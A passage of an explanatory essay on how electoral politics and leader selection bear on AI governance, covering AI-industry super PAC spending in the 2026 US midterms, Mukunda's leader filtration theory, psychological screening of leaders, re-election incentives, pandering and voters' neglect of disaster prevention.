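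Some advertisements in this race did mention AI. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that an early one claimed laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Others attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. Committees that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to support him, most of it from the Public First network. He lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026 by about 39% to 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

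We can't safely conclude from this race that the industry's money beat Bores, or that the other side's larger sum was wasted. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman and had his support, as well as that of the state's governor. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent. Bores had been a minor contender until the attack gave him publicity, as Weigel (2025) observed at the time in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

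On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%, as the other candidates faded. Bores's share of their combined chances rose from about 14% to 31%. The attack or the $19 million may have helped him, or he may just have been a good candidate.

Leading the Future probably also wanted to frighten other politicians. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and in Transformer's view the campaign against Bores was a similar attempt to make an example of someone. The attempt provoked opposition. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from the AI companies, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's own staff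 protested. Still, the threat may have worked on some politicians. It would be very hard to tell, because nobody keeps a record of legislators who quietly decide not to sponsor a bill.

### Why counting wins doesn't measure influence

After the general election in November, both networks claimed success. Public First backed 17 candidates, 10 of whom won, and Leading the Future backed 48, 41 of whom won. Two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published these figures. Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. The new members of Congress include two Democrats whom Public First supported, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Each was the architect of one of the country's most sweeping state AI laws.

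Leading the Future's success rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%, but a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway, and Leading the Future supported many in safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that candidates win 98% of the time in safe seats and 50% of the time in close races. Even if money has no effect, a network that backs 36 safe candidates and 12 in close races should expect about 41 of its 48 to win, or 85%, while a network that backs three safe candidates and 14 in close races should expect about 10 of its 17 to win, or 59%.

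National swings also matter a lot. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Republicans in Texas also lost nearly all the statewide races after Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on them, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

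The same swing helped Public First. Rutinel made his work on AI law central to his campaign, but he was also a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats. Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was bound to win, so if Public First's money helped him, it helped him against other Democrats.

Both networks seem to have understood this. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Advertising probably has more effect in a primary, where many voters don't recognise the names and can't use party labels to choose. Measuring how much more would require assigning the money at random, as the researchers in Sierra Leone did with their debates and polls, and donors are unlikely to agree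 to that.

Donors may also not get the policy they paid for even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state regulation of AI. The citizen-candidate models would predict this, since nothing in them binds a winner to promises made to voters or to what donors hoped for.

But Leading the Future may not need much loyalty. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 reluctant senators can stop one. Supporters of stricter rules need a majority in the House, 60 senators and usually the president's signature. A group that mainly wants to prevent strict laws therefore gains more from the same number of friendly legislators than a group that wants to pass them.

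### What voters knew and cared about

Voters in 2026 were wary of AI, but most had more pressing concerns. About four in ten said the economy was the country's most important issue, and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that in the same poll, about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote. About nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

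Voters felt more strongly about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Three quarters would oppose one in their own community.

These answers show how voters felt about AI, not how much they knew about it. An August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, offers a better clue because it let people explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. The most common reason, given by 28%, was damage to the environment. Another 15% mentioned noise and other harm to their quality of life, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry in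 general.

In the survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after allowing for party loyalty and ideology. The issue may have won the Democrats votes. But people who had already turned against the Republicans may also have adopted the Democrats' view of data centres, and a single survey can't rule this out.

A vote about data centres is a poor way to select leaders for their judgement about advanced AI. Somebody who wants to keep a data centre out of their county may have any opinion, or none, about how the government should test a dangerous model. Politicians can also change their position on data centres quickly when opinion turns. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026, as the backlash grew, he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa,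 who told voters that the pause was "in name only". Voters could check whether the state was still issuing permits, but they couldn't learn from that whether Abbott had changed his mind about AI.

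## Screening leaders for exceptional ability and for dangerous traits

Voters can find out how long other politicians have watched a candidate at work, even if they can't tell how she would govern. A candidate who has spent twenty years rising through a party has met many rivals and superiors with a chance to stop her, while one whose first campaign is for the presidency has met hardly any. Mukunda's 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, argued that this difference helps to predict whether a leader will be ordinary or extreme.

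His Leader Filtration Theory has two stages. In the first, filtration, an organisation vets candidates repeatedly. Suppose an army promotes one officer in five at each of four ranks, and every promotion board turns down anyone who seems odd. Only one officer in 625 gets through all four. Those officers will be competent and much alike, so it hardly matters which of them ends up in command. An unfiltered leader, one who skips this process, may be very different from anyone else who could have got the job. In the second stage, the leader meets resistance from inside and outside the organisation, and an unfiltered leader has a large effect only if that resistance is weak.

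According to Big Think, Mukunda measures a leader's impact against what would have happened under the most likely alternative. Jack Welch, for example, was by most accounts an enormously successful head of General Electric, but his own impact may have been small, because the company was so good at picking managers that another candidate would probably have done very well too.

Abraham Lincoln is an example of the opposite. William Seward, a former governor and senator, was the favourite for the Republican nomination in 1860. NPR's *Decision Time* (2012) describes how Lincoln's campaign printed fake convention tickets and filled the hall with loud supporters. Lincoln won, and Seward joined his cabinet. When Southern militia surrounded the Union soldiers at Fort Sumter, Seward thought the South was bluffing and wanted to ignore it, while other advisers wanted to declare war. Lincoln sent supplies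 instead. The Confederates fired first, which united a divided North. Mukunda thinks there might have been no war under Seward.

### The record of forty presidents

Mukunda tested the theory on 40 American presidents. He combined historians' rankings into one list and classified each president as filtered or unfiltered. *Does experience really count for leaders?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012) gives his dividing line as eight years in national elective office before the presidency. He counted 19 of the 40 as unfiltered. He told NPR that Britain has had at most three unfiltered prime ministers since 1832.

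| Place in the ranking | Unfiltered presidents |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | 7: Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt, Washington, Theodore Roosevelt, Wilson, Eisenhower, Polk |
| Middle 20 | 4 |
| Bottom 10 | 8: Harding, Pierce, Andrew Johnson, George W. Bush, Grant, Fillmore, Tyler, Coolidge |

If filtration made no difference, 15 or more of the 19 unfiltered presidents would land in the top or bottom ten only about once in 1,600 tries. The evidence that unfiltered presidents are more likely to be among the worst is stronger than the evidence that they are more likely to be among the best. Chance alone would put eight or more of them in the bottom ten about 2% of the time, and seven or more in the top ten about 10% of the time.

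Mukunda's classification is open to doubt because the eight-year rule doesn't reproduce his list. James Polk counts as unfiltered despite 14 years in the House of Representatives, while Bill Clinton counts as filtered though he had never held national office. Mukunda must also have considered how each man got the job. That is reasonable, but anyone making that judgement already knows how the presidency turned out. Eisenhower and Grant also count as unfiltered, although both had risen to the top of the army, a standard example of strict filtration. Winston Churchill counts as unfiltered after most of forty years in parliament. His party had kept him out of government through the 1930s and took him back only because of the war, so arguably the filter had rejected him. But a theory is harder to prove wrong if it can count both a newcomer and a veteran as unfiltered.

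The rankings are another weakness. *War and Presidential Greatness* (Henderson and Gochenour, 2012) notes that the rankings are remarkably consistent from survey to survey, but historians may all share the same bias. The paper finds that presidents rank higher when a larger share of Americans died in war during their time in office. Historians' opinions also change. In C-SPAN's surveys of historians, Grant's reputation has risen the most and Woodrow Wilson's has fallen the most, partly because of their records on race (Los Angeles Times, 2021). If Grant and Wilson are moved to the middle and replaced by filtered presidents, 13 of the 20 presidents at the two ends are unfiltered, and chance would produce a result at least that strong about 3% of the time.

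Later presidents provide a fairer test, since their rankings didn't exist when Mukunda devised the theory. In 2012 he called Barack Obama unfiltered, and C-SPAN (2021) reported that Obama had entered historians' top ten. The same survey ranked Donald Trump 41st out of 44. In *Picking Presidents*, Mukunda calls Trump the least filtered president ever, because he had never worked in government before taking office, and Joe Biden the most filtered, because he had spent 44 years as a senator and vice president. KERO reported that a survey of scholars published in 2024 ranked Biden 14th and Trump last. Scholars' politics may have influenced these rankings, although Digi24's *Este Donald Trump „cel mai mare” președinte al SUA?* reports that those on the left and right agreed about Trump. All three presidents fit the theory, but they are a very small sample.

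Company accounts offer a way to measure leaders' performance without relying on historians' opinions. In *CEO selection as risk-taking*, Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues (2019) examined 1,027 changes of chief executive at American public companies, from small to large. They classed as outsiders the 43% of new chiefs who had joined the company within the two years before taking over. They compared profits as a share of the company's assets before and after each change, adjusting for the performance of the rest of the industry. Companies under outsiders had larger improvements and larger declines than companies under insiders. Earlier research had found little difference between the two groups on average.

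This supports the theory, though the cause is somewhat uncertain. Boards often hire outsiders when a company is in trouble, and troubled companies may have more erratic profits whoever runs them. Quigley and colleagues tried to adjust for this. They also assume that chief executives substantially affect profits, whereas Berry and Fowler found no clear effect on the same measure.

### When an exceptional leader is worth the risk

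Suppose leader quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 in both groups, and a standard deviation of 1 for filtered leaders and 2 for unfiltered ones. Then about 2% of filtered leaders and 16% of unfiltered leaders are above +2, and the same percentages are below −2.

Whether a country should prefer a filtered or an unfiltered leader depends on how good its leader has to be. If things will go well under anybody better than −2, a filtered leader is good enough 98% of the time and an unfiltered one 84% of the time. If only somebody better than +2 can prevent a disaster, a filtered leader is good enough 2% of the time and an unfiltered one 16% of the time. A country that doesn't know which situation it is in should choose the unfiltered leader only if it thinks the second situation is more likely than the first.

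Even that is probably too generous to unfiltered leaders, because vetting should also raise the average. Mukunda told Koch, in *The making of a stellar president*, that an insider is the better choice on average, and he told NPR that there are many more ways to fail than to succeed. If filtered leaders average 0.5 instead of 0, choosing an unfiltered leader makes sense only when the chance that ordinary leadership will fail exceeds about 62%. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5% in 2023 and at 10% in the round published in September 2026. A country that took either figure as the chance that ordinary leadership will fail should prefer a filtered leader.

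Mukunda's example of a good time to gamble is Britain in 1940, when no outcome could have been worse than losing to the Nazis. A government that is worried about AI but still controls it is in a different position, because it has a great deal left to lose.

A filtered leader is a safe choice only if the organisation filters for the right things. James Buchanan, whom many historians consider the worst US president, was the second most experienced person ever elected to the office. Mukunda explains that the Democratic nomination then required two thirds of the delegates, so nobody could win it without Southern support, and by the 1850s the South rejected anyone who opposed slavery. Buchanan let the Southern states secede, as his career suggested he would. A party whose candidates all needed the approval of AI companies, or of the industry's opponents, could likewise produce capable leaders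 who were predictably wrong about AI.

Better vetting of vice presidents might prevent some failures with few drawbacks. Five of the 15 unfiltered presidents at the two ends of the ranking took office because their predecessor died, and four of those five are in the bottom ten. Parties often choose a running mate to win votes. Lincoln, for example, picked Andrew Johnson to attract Democrats who supported the war, and Johnson went on to undo much of what the war had achieved for Black Americans. The Democrats took more care in 1944, when party leaders didn't expect Franklin Roosevelt to survive another term. They replaced Vice President Henry Wallace, whom they thought too sympathetic to the Soviet Union, with Harry Truman, a senator they knew well. Wallace's supporters were about to renominate him when the leaders shut down the convention by claiming that it violated the fire code.

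A country that does want an exceptional leader can try to improve its odds. Mukunda recommends looking for managerial skill and for what the psychologist Dean Simonton calls Intellectual Brilliance, a mixture of intellect, curiosity and inventiveness. Theodore Roosevelt, for example, had written 12 books and run New York City's police before he became president. Mukunda also recommends avoiding candidates with addictions, simplistic ideologies or certain dark personality traits. Such people often make a strong first impression but wear others out later, so they do best where nobody vets them for long.

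### Cruelty and narcissism in dictators

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) proposed screening leaders directly for four of these traits. Machiavellianism means manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, without concern for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and an excessive need for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. The four tend to occur together, and they come in degrees. Many people enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the very few who would enjoy watching torture.

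Their main evidence is historical. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered the victims' loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed, and according to his minister Albert Speer he had the film shown again and again. All three also spent enormous resources on making their people worship them.

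These men are famous because of the harm they did, so we can't infer from them how often people like them do harm. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in leaders who did good, and that instability and extremist ideologies may explain more than personality does. They respond that Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. The comparison is suggestive, but both men governed after Stalin's terror had given the party strong reasons to avoid another.

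The case for screening requires only that personality makes a substantial difference when a ruler has few limits, even if it isn't the main cause of atrocities. Advanced AI could remove the limits that remain. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI and technology that kept him alive forever. They also expect reckless people developing AI to ignore warning signs, which could cause an unintended disaster.

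Ordinary judgement is a poor safeguard against dangerous leaders. Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but he didn't think his own trust in Stalin was mistaken. A long career doesn't always expose dangerous traits either. Stalin had been a Bolshevik for nearly twenty years when he became the party's general secretary in 1922, but the party had little objection to ruthlessness.

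### The arithmetic of a screening test

Psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of the population, and people with these traits may be more eager than others to gain power. Suppose that 5% of candidates for high office are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
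|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| All candidates | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct, so a politician flagged by this test is probably not a psychopath. The test is right about most people, but so few candidates are dangerous that false alarms outnumber correct flags.

The test is still very useful for the whole group. Only 10 of the 865 candidates who pass are dangerous, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% before screening. If a country picked four leaders in succession at random from the candidates, the chance of getting at least one dangerous leader would be about 19% without the test and under 5% with it.

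The test also excludes 95 harmless people. Giving a second test to the 135 people it flagged would help. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it clears all but about 10 of the 95. About 77% of the people still flagged are then dangerous, as are 1.9% of those who pass. But the mistakes may well be related, since a charming liar who deceives one interviewer will probably deceive the next.

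It also matters which harmless people the test excludes. If they are mostly unusual people, the test is one more filter that removes some of the best potential leaders along with the worst. If Lincoln suffered from depression, as Mukunda believes, a careless psychological test might have kept him out of office. Whitford and Elkind question Mukunda's confidence that he did.

### Objections to screening

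The most dangerous candidates have the strongest reasons to fake their answers on a test, and are often the best at it. Most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever person can see which answers to give. In an online survey of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering too. Few would admit this when applying to be president. If faking reduced the share of dangerous candidates caught from 80% to 20%, they would still make up 4.5% of those who passed, and the test would still exclude 95 harmless people. It might even do harm by making the 40 dangerous candidates who passed seem trustworthy.

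Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that are hard to manipulate. They suggest asking former colleagues, checking people's backgrounds and eventually using brain scans. Other researchers have since discussed measuring how people's pupils or startle reflexes respond to distressing pictures. But measures that are hard to fake are usually much noisier than questionnaires. Secret tests of conduct may be more promising. Some police forces use them, giving officers a chance to behave dishonestly. When 80,000 Hours published *Risks from malevolent actors*, which considers making the absence of malevolence a condition of political office, it knew of very little work on the subject. No test today is good enough to decide who may hold office.

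A government could also use such a test to falsely brand its rivals as psychopaths, as Althaus and Baumann recognise. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals. Althaus and Baumann compare screening to a security clearance, which already involves interviews with former spouses and neighbours and sometimes a lie detector. But this test could decide whom the public may vote for, whereas a clearance usually decides whether an official may see secrets. It would be safer for parties to test their own applicants, as the British Conservatives did for other qualities, and for company boards to test the people they want to run AI companies, because a party or board that abused the test would exclude people only from its own posts.

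Experts also can't replace a test by diagnosing politicians from a distance. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* published the opinions of 1,189 psychiatrists who had not examined Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, but considered him psychologically unfit for office. Goldwater sued the magazine and won, and the American Psychiatric Association has since told its members not to give professional opinions on public figures they haven't examined. Partisanship makes the problem worse, because people readily see malice in their opponents and overlook it on their own side. Voters can still judge conduct without a diagnosis, by asking whether a candidate has cheated business partners, threatened subordinates or refused to accept rules that applied to everyone else.

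Some of these traits may be useful in a crisis. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and his colleagues found in 2012 that presidents whom biographers described as fearless and dominant, traits found in some kinds of psychopathy, also got better ratings for handling crises. That evidence has the same weaknesses as the presidential rankings. Althaus and Baumann agree that some narcissism and Machiavellianism may benefit politicians, and they worry that some voters want leaders with these traits. But a leader can be bold without being cruel, so a test could ignore fearlessness and look for traits that would not have helped Lincoln at Fort Sumter, such as pleasure in hurting people or a lack of guilt.

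Even a perfect test of candidates would miss people who change in office. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that power tends to corrupt, so someone who honestly passed at forty might fail after ten years as president. Retesting leaders in office would be much harder because they may have power over their testers.

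## What office rewards and what leaders are told

Screening can only sort people before they take office, but the rewards of office keep affecting how they act once they hold it. Even a selfish president may govern well in the first term in order to win a second.

### Re-election as a reason to behave

The economist Robert Barro in 1973 and the political scientist John Ferejohn in 1986 built the first models of this idea. In these models, voters control politicians by voting out those who don't perform (Acemoglu 2017, *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*). How much control voters have depends on how much another term is worth to the politician. Suppose an incumbent could steal 100 this term, and another term is worth 40 to him. If voters will re-elect him only if he steals nothing, he will steal the whole 100 and leave. They do better to re-elect him as long as he steals no more than 60,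 because stealing 60 and getting another term is worth as much to him as stealing 100 and leaving. Voters could insist on complete honesty only if another term were worth at least 100 to him.

All the politicians in that example are equally selfish. Besley, in *Paying Politicians*, uses a model in which their character differs and voters can't see it, with a limit of two terms. In a simple version, public-spirited incumbents always behave well. A selfish one behaves well in the first term if

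(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*V* > *r*,

where *r* is what he would gain now by behaving badly, *V* is the value of a second term, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are his chances of re-election after good and bad conduct. If good conduct raises his chances from 20% to 70% and a second term is worth 100, he will turn down any bribe below 50. Part of *V* is what he can take in the second term, when he has no election left to lose. He may therefore behave well now because he plans to behave badly later.

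Good conduct is then weak evidence of good character, as with the sports club's dishonest treasurer. Suppose that half of incumbents are public-spirited and that 60% of the selfish ones behave well to get re-elected. Of 100 incumbents, 50 behave well because of their character and 30 because they want another term. A voter who sees good conduct should be 62.5% confident (50 out of 80) that the incumbent is public-spirited, up from 50% before the term began.

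The table compares this case with two extremes. It assumes that voters replace anyone who behaves badly with a newcomer from the same pool, and that no election follows the second term, so any selfish person serving that term behaves badly.

| Selfish incumbents who behave well in the first term | Good conduct, first term | Voter's confidence after good conduct | Good conduct, second term |
|---|---|---|---|
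| None | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 60% | 80% | 62.5% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Strong incentives improve the first term by more than they worsen the second, so they are worth having if both terms matter equally. They do more harm than good if the second term matters more than twice as much as the first. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) show in *Accountability and Information in Elections* that voters can lose overall when stronger accountability stops them from learning which leaders are good. Decisions about advanced AI could well be this unevenly divided between terms. A president might spend a quiet first term signing voluntary accords with AI companies and face the decisive choice in the second.

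Real politicians respond to these incentives. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of Brazilian towns to show that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their last term. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) estimated a model of this kind with data on American governors. They found that the prospect of re-election made governors work harder and that elections also selected better governors, though this second effect was weaker. Voters were about 4% better off with a two-term limit than they would have been with a single term.

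The US Constitution doesn't allow anyone to be elected president more than twice, so the hope of re-election can't make President Trump careful about AI during his second term, which ends in January 2029. The same will be true of any later president in a second term. Trump may still care about his reputation, his party or his successor, and Congress can still obstruct him.

### Doing what is popular instead of what is right

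Incumbents who want another term may also do what voters mistakenly want. In *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts analysed a leader who has better information than the public and believes the popular policy is wrong. Voters want a competent leader, but they may not learn before the election whether the policy worked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president thinks an unpopular policy is 80% likely to be right. If voters find out in time whether he chose correctly, they re-elect him 90% of the time if he did and 10% if he didn't. If they don't find out, they can judge him only by the choice itself, and they re-elect him 60% of the time after the popular choice and 30% after the unpopular one. The unpopular policy gives him a better chance of re-election only if voters have more than about a 38% chance of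 finding out in time. Below that, the advice for a president who cares most about winning is, as Stanford GSB (2011) summed it up, "When in doubt, do the popular thing." Such a president will pander, meaning that he will knowingly choose the policy he thinks is worse because it is popular.

Pandering is most tempting in a close race. A leader who is sure to win can afford an unpopular decision, and one who is sure to lose has nothing to protect. The record of American presidents fits this. According to Newswise, Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that presidents were readiest to take unpopular positions when their approval ratings were well above or well below average. (Unpopularity is no proof of courage, though. In the model, some leaders choose a policy that is both unpopular and bad, because it makes them look well informed.)

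One remedy is to give the decision to someone who doesn't face election. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole concluded that insulation from voters helps most when the public knows little about which action is best, when learning more is hard, and when the results of a decision take a long time to appear. All three conditions apply to deciding whether a new AI model is safe to release.

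But insulation also protects officials with bad aims. Suppose that the popular choice is right 55% of the time and elected officials always follow it, while insulated officials know the right choice and make it if they share the public's aims. Insulated officials will then be right more often than elected ones if 70% of them share those aims, but less often if only 40% do. The case for insulating an AI regulator therefore depends on how a country picks the regulator and whether anyone can overrule a bad one.

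### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Preventing disasters is a hard test of electoral incentives because voters rarely see what a good decision achieved. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties across five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning.

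Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, even when the government started and finished a project within a single presidential term.

Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things like levees. The margin of error on the underlying estimate puts the single-cycle figure anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. These figures are averages, and an additional dollar would probably prevent less damage, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

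Presidents' spending largely fit these incentives. For every dollar of relief, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness in the years before the 1988 election and 5 cents in the years before the 2004 election. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) describes a similar pattern in more recent research. Prevention plans reduced the harm disasters did to public budgets, but voters did not reward the politicians responsible.

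Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted the government also favoured prevention. The researchers also asked about governors running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief.

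People may answer surveys more responsibly than they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 proposals for disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put to voters at general elections in that period. Eleven proposals are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but the results count against the idea that voters don't want it.

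The two sets of results are compatible if voters would reward prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, and a ballot also shows voters the proposal. In an ordinary election, few people know how much their president spent on levees. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this explanation fully because they had no measure of news coverage. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, much as party officials in Sierra Leone misjudged which candidates their voters preferred. Short said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention, which is good advice if they can also get voters to notice.

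Voters who hear about spending on prevention may still not reward it if they distrust the motive. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a model to show that fully rational voters may re-elect leaders who they know spend too little on prevention, and punish those who spend more, because voters can't see why a leader wants to spend. If the politicians keenest to build levees tend to have friends in construction, a voter who wants more levees may still take a big levee programme as a bad sign about the leader. AI rules invite the same suspicion. Compulsory testing suits large companies, so a president who agreed with OpenAI's call for it could seem to be favouring the company.

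### Preventing a catastrophe that nobody sees

Voters can see a levee hold back a flood, but they may see no sign that their government has prevented an AI catastrophe. Suppose a safety rule costs each voter 1 unit and lowers the chance of a catastrophe during the next term from 5% to 4%, and a catastrophe would cost each voter 1,000 units. The rule is then worth 10 units to each voter, ten times its cost. If 100 countries adopt the rule and 100 don't, we would expect 96 of the first group and 95 of the second to get through the term without a catastrophe. Voters in those 96 countries would have borne the cost of the rule without seeing any benefit, and nobody could tell which country it had saved.

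The incentive for the leader is just as weak. Even if a catastrophe would certainly end his career, the rule improves his chance of keeping office by only about 1 percentage point. If it also annoyed enough voters, donors or companies to lower that chance by 2 points, he would be more likely to keep office without it. A leader who weighs the long term would still adopt the rule, even though it wouldn't help him stay in office.

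Governments do sometimes invest heavily in prevention. Healy and Malhotra mention that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government invested in airline security, which passengers could see every time they flew. A disaster elsewhere can also lead voters to support prevention. Experts called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but voters did not approve $4.1 billion for flood control until 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. The effect may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection the top concern, though the survey questions differed somewhat.

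A serious but limited AI accident might therefore make strict rules popular for a year or two, and leaders who had a good bill ready could use that time to pass it. But if the first serious accident were also irreversible, public support for strict rules would come too late to prevent the harm.

Better information may do more than frightening experiences to build support for preparedness. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans about disaster policy, including whether they would vote for a dam that would reduce future flood damage by $20 million. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to support for preparedness. Patient people and those who learned that it was cheap or effective supported it more. Learning these facts had similar effects on Republicans and Democrats.

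Nobody can give voters comparable figures for AI, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes like the flood records engineers use to estimate how much damage a dam will prevent. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in the wrong measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Elections push leaders towards waiting, because the cost of acting comes first and voters can see it. The US government's AI testing centre costs each American about 3 cents a year.

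Leaders can make some prevention visible, for instance by publishing the dangerous abilities that tests found in a model and the changes its developer then made. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez's *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* describes an encouraging case from Mexico City, where a programme helped individual households cope with water shortages, a benefit each household could see. Healy and Malhotra found that even relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. But an AI safeguard protects everybody at once, so no voter receives an individual benefit to reward.

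### Whether office changes people

The discussion so far has assumed that rewards change leaders' conduct but not their character. The best evidence from elected leaders suggests that power does not corrupt their character, despite the saying that it does.

Landmann and Vollan (2024), in *Pro-sociality of local democratic leaders*, compared candidates who had narrowly won village elections in the Philippines with candidates who had narrowly lost. Comparing leaders with ordinary villagers could mislead, because kinder people may be more likely to win. Narrow winners and losers should be much alike at the time of the election, so any later difference probably comes from holding office. Both groups played games for real money that measured solidarity with others. The winners made more pro-social choices than the losers two years after the election, and still did after six years.

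A separate experiment suggested a reason. Villagers expect leaders to be generous, and leaders seem to adopt this expectation as their own standard. An earlier summary of the research, published by GIGA, adds that winning made leaders think better of their constituents. A village leader can easily learn what people expect because he lives among them, but this may be much harder for a president surrounded by staff and guards.

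The way people get power may matter as well. *The social preferences of democratically elected decision makers* (2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants invested on behalf of others. Leaders chosen by vote were more altruistic than those chosen at random or by ability, although their groups earned no more in total. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* describes an experiment in which some people could gain power by reporting false numbers. Those who did then shared less money with their partners. But when the partner could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, the dishonest people offered more.

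Too much power over others may still corrupt. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published experiments in which leaders decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

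These results are compatible. The Philippine leaders had modest powers and had to face their neighbours, while Bendahan's leaders could do as they liked. Most of the experiments involved small sums and short periods, so they are weak evidence about a ruler with an army. But they give some reason to expect that ordinary elected office can improve people, and that the same people might become worse if advanced AI freed them from having to please anyone.

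### Whether officials act on evidence

A leader with good aims and good incentives can still decide badly if she receives wrong information or ignores accurate information. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, reports experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities that tested how politicians respond to research.

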